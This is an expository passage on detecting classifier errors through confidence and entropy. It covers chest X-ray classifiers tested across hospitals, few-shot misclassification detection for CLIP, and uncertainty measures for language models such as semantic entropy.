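Li and colleagues paired MSP with separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs. They found clear gains when the new images were very different from the training data, but little benefit when they were similar. People are also less likely to notice shifts of the second kind.

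### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested error detection on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both networks on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the networks classified up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, as present or absent, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

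They measured confidence as the distance between a finding's logit and its decision threshold, not as entropy. The two measures rank decisions differently unless the threshold is a probability of 0.5. If the network reports a finding whenever its probability exceeds 0.2, a probability of 0.21 is barely enough to report it, but entropy is highest at 0.5. Entropy suits classifiers that choose the most likely class, but it can mislead when the decision uses another threshold.

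They also tested whether saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that contributed to a prediction, could reveal mistakes. A map that highlights areas outside the chest might suggest an error. The table gives results for the findings that DenseNet-121 reported as present. Its last column shows the effect of adding a measure of how concentrated the map is on the chest to a detector that already used confidence and the agreement between predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image.

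| Hospital | Reported findings that were wrong | AUROC of confidence | Change in AUROC from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Confidence was a weak detector of mistakes everywhere, but still useful. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the reported findings lowered the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%. Adding the map made detection there worse. At the NIH, maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with wrong findings, so the combined detector learned to treat them as a sign of error, but in Hanoi they were more common with correct findings. Any detector that learns from labelled mistakes at one site could fail in the same way at another.

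The classifier's own thresholds transferred even less well between hospitals. DenseNet-121 detected 42% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford cases with an AUROC of 0.83. A hospital would therefore need its own labelled cases to set the thresholds, even if the classifier still ranked cases well there.

### Vision-language models

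A vision-language model such as CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, so the usual scores and curves apply unchanged.

In *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured the AUROC of CLIP's MSP with and without extra training on 16 labelled images per class. CoOp adjusts the text for each class. The new method, FSMisD, also trains on the crops of each image that match its class least, so that the model becomes less confident when part of the object is missing. The table adds the AUGRC for ImageNet, calculated from the accuracy and AUROC.

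| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet AUGRC | ImageNet-A AUROC | ImageNet-R AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no extra training | 66.7% | 0.697 | 0.123 | 0.725 | 0.870 |
| CoOp | 71.4% | 0.828 | 0.076 | 0.772 | 0.883 |
| FSMisD | 72.0% | 0.831 | 0.073 | 0.774 | 0.884 |

Most of the gain comes from training on a few labelled images. CoOp alone lowers the AUGRC by 38%, and FSMisD, the method designed for error detection, brings the total reduction to 40%. Without this training, the classifier ranks its ImageNet mistakes poorly, so large-scale pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

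### Language models

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question is a classifier. It assigns a logit to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a softmax over the tokens for the options A to D gives four probabilities. Entropy, MSP and both curves then work as before. The total probability of all other tokens is worth checking, because the four renormalized probabilities mean little if the other tokens hold most of the probability.

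Entropy needs more careful interpretation when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, choosing B six times and C four times, and each time gives its final letter a probability of 0.99. The entropy of any single answer is at most 0.07 nats, because it reflects only what the model would write after that particular chain of reasoning. The entropy of the ten answers together is about 0.67 nats, which reflects the model's uncertainty across runs. Calculating it requires running the model several times, as with an ensemble.

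Free-text answers need a different entropy because many sentences can express the same answer. If a model answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times, the entropy over the wordings is 1.09 nats, though all ten give the same answer. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and is computed over the groups. Here there is only one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. It would also be zero if all ten answers named the same wrong city.
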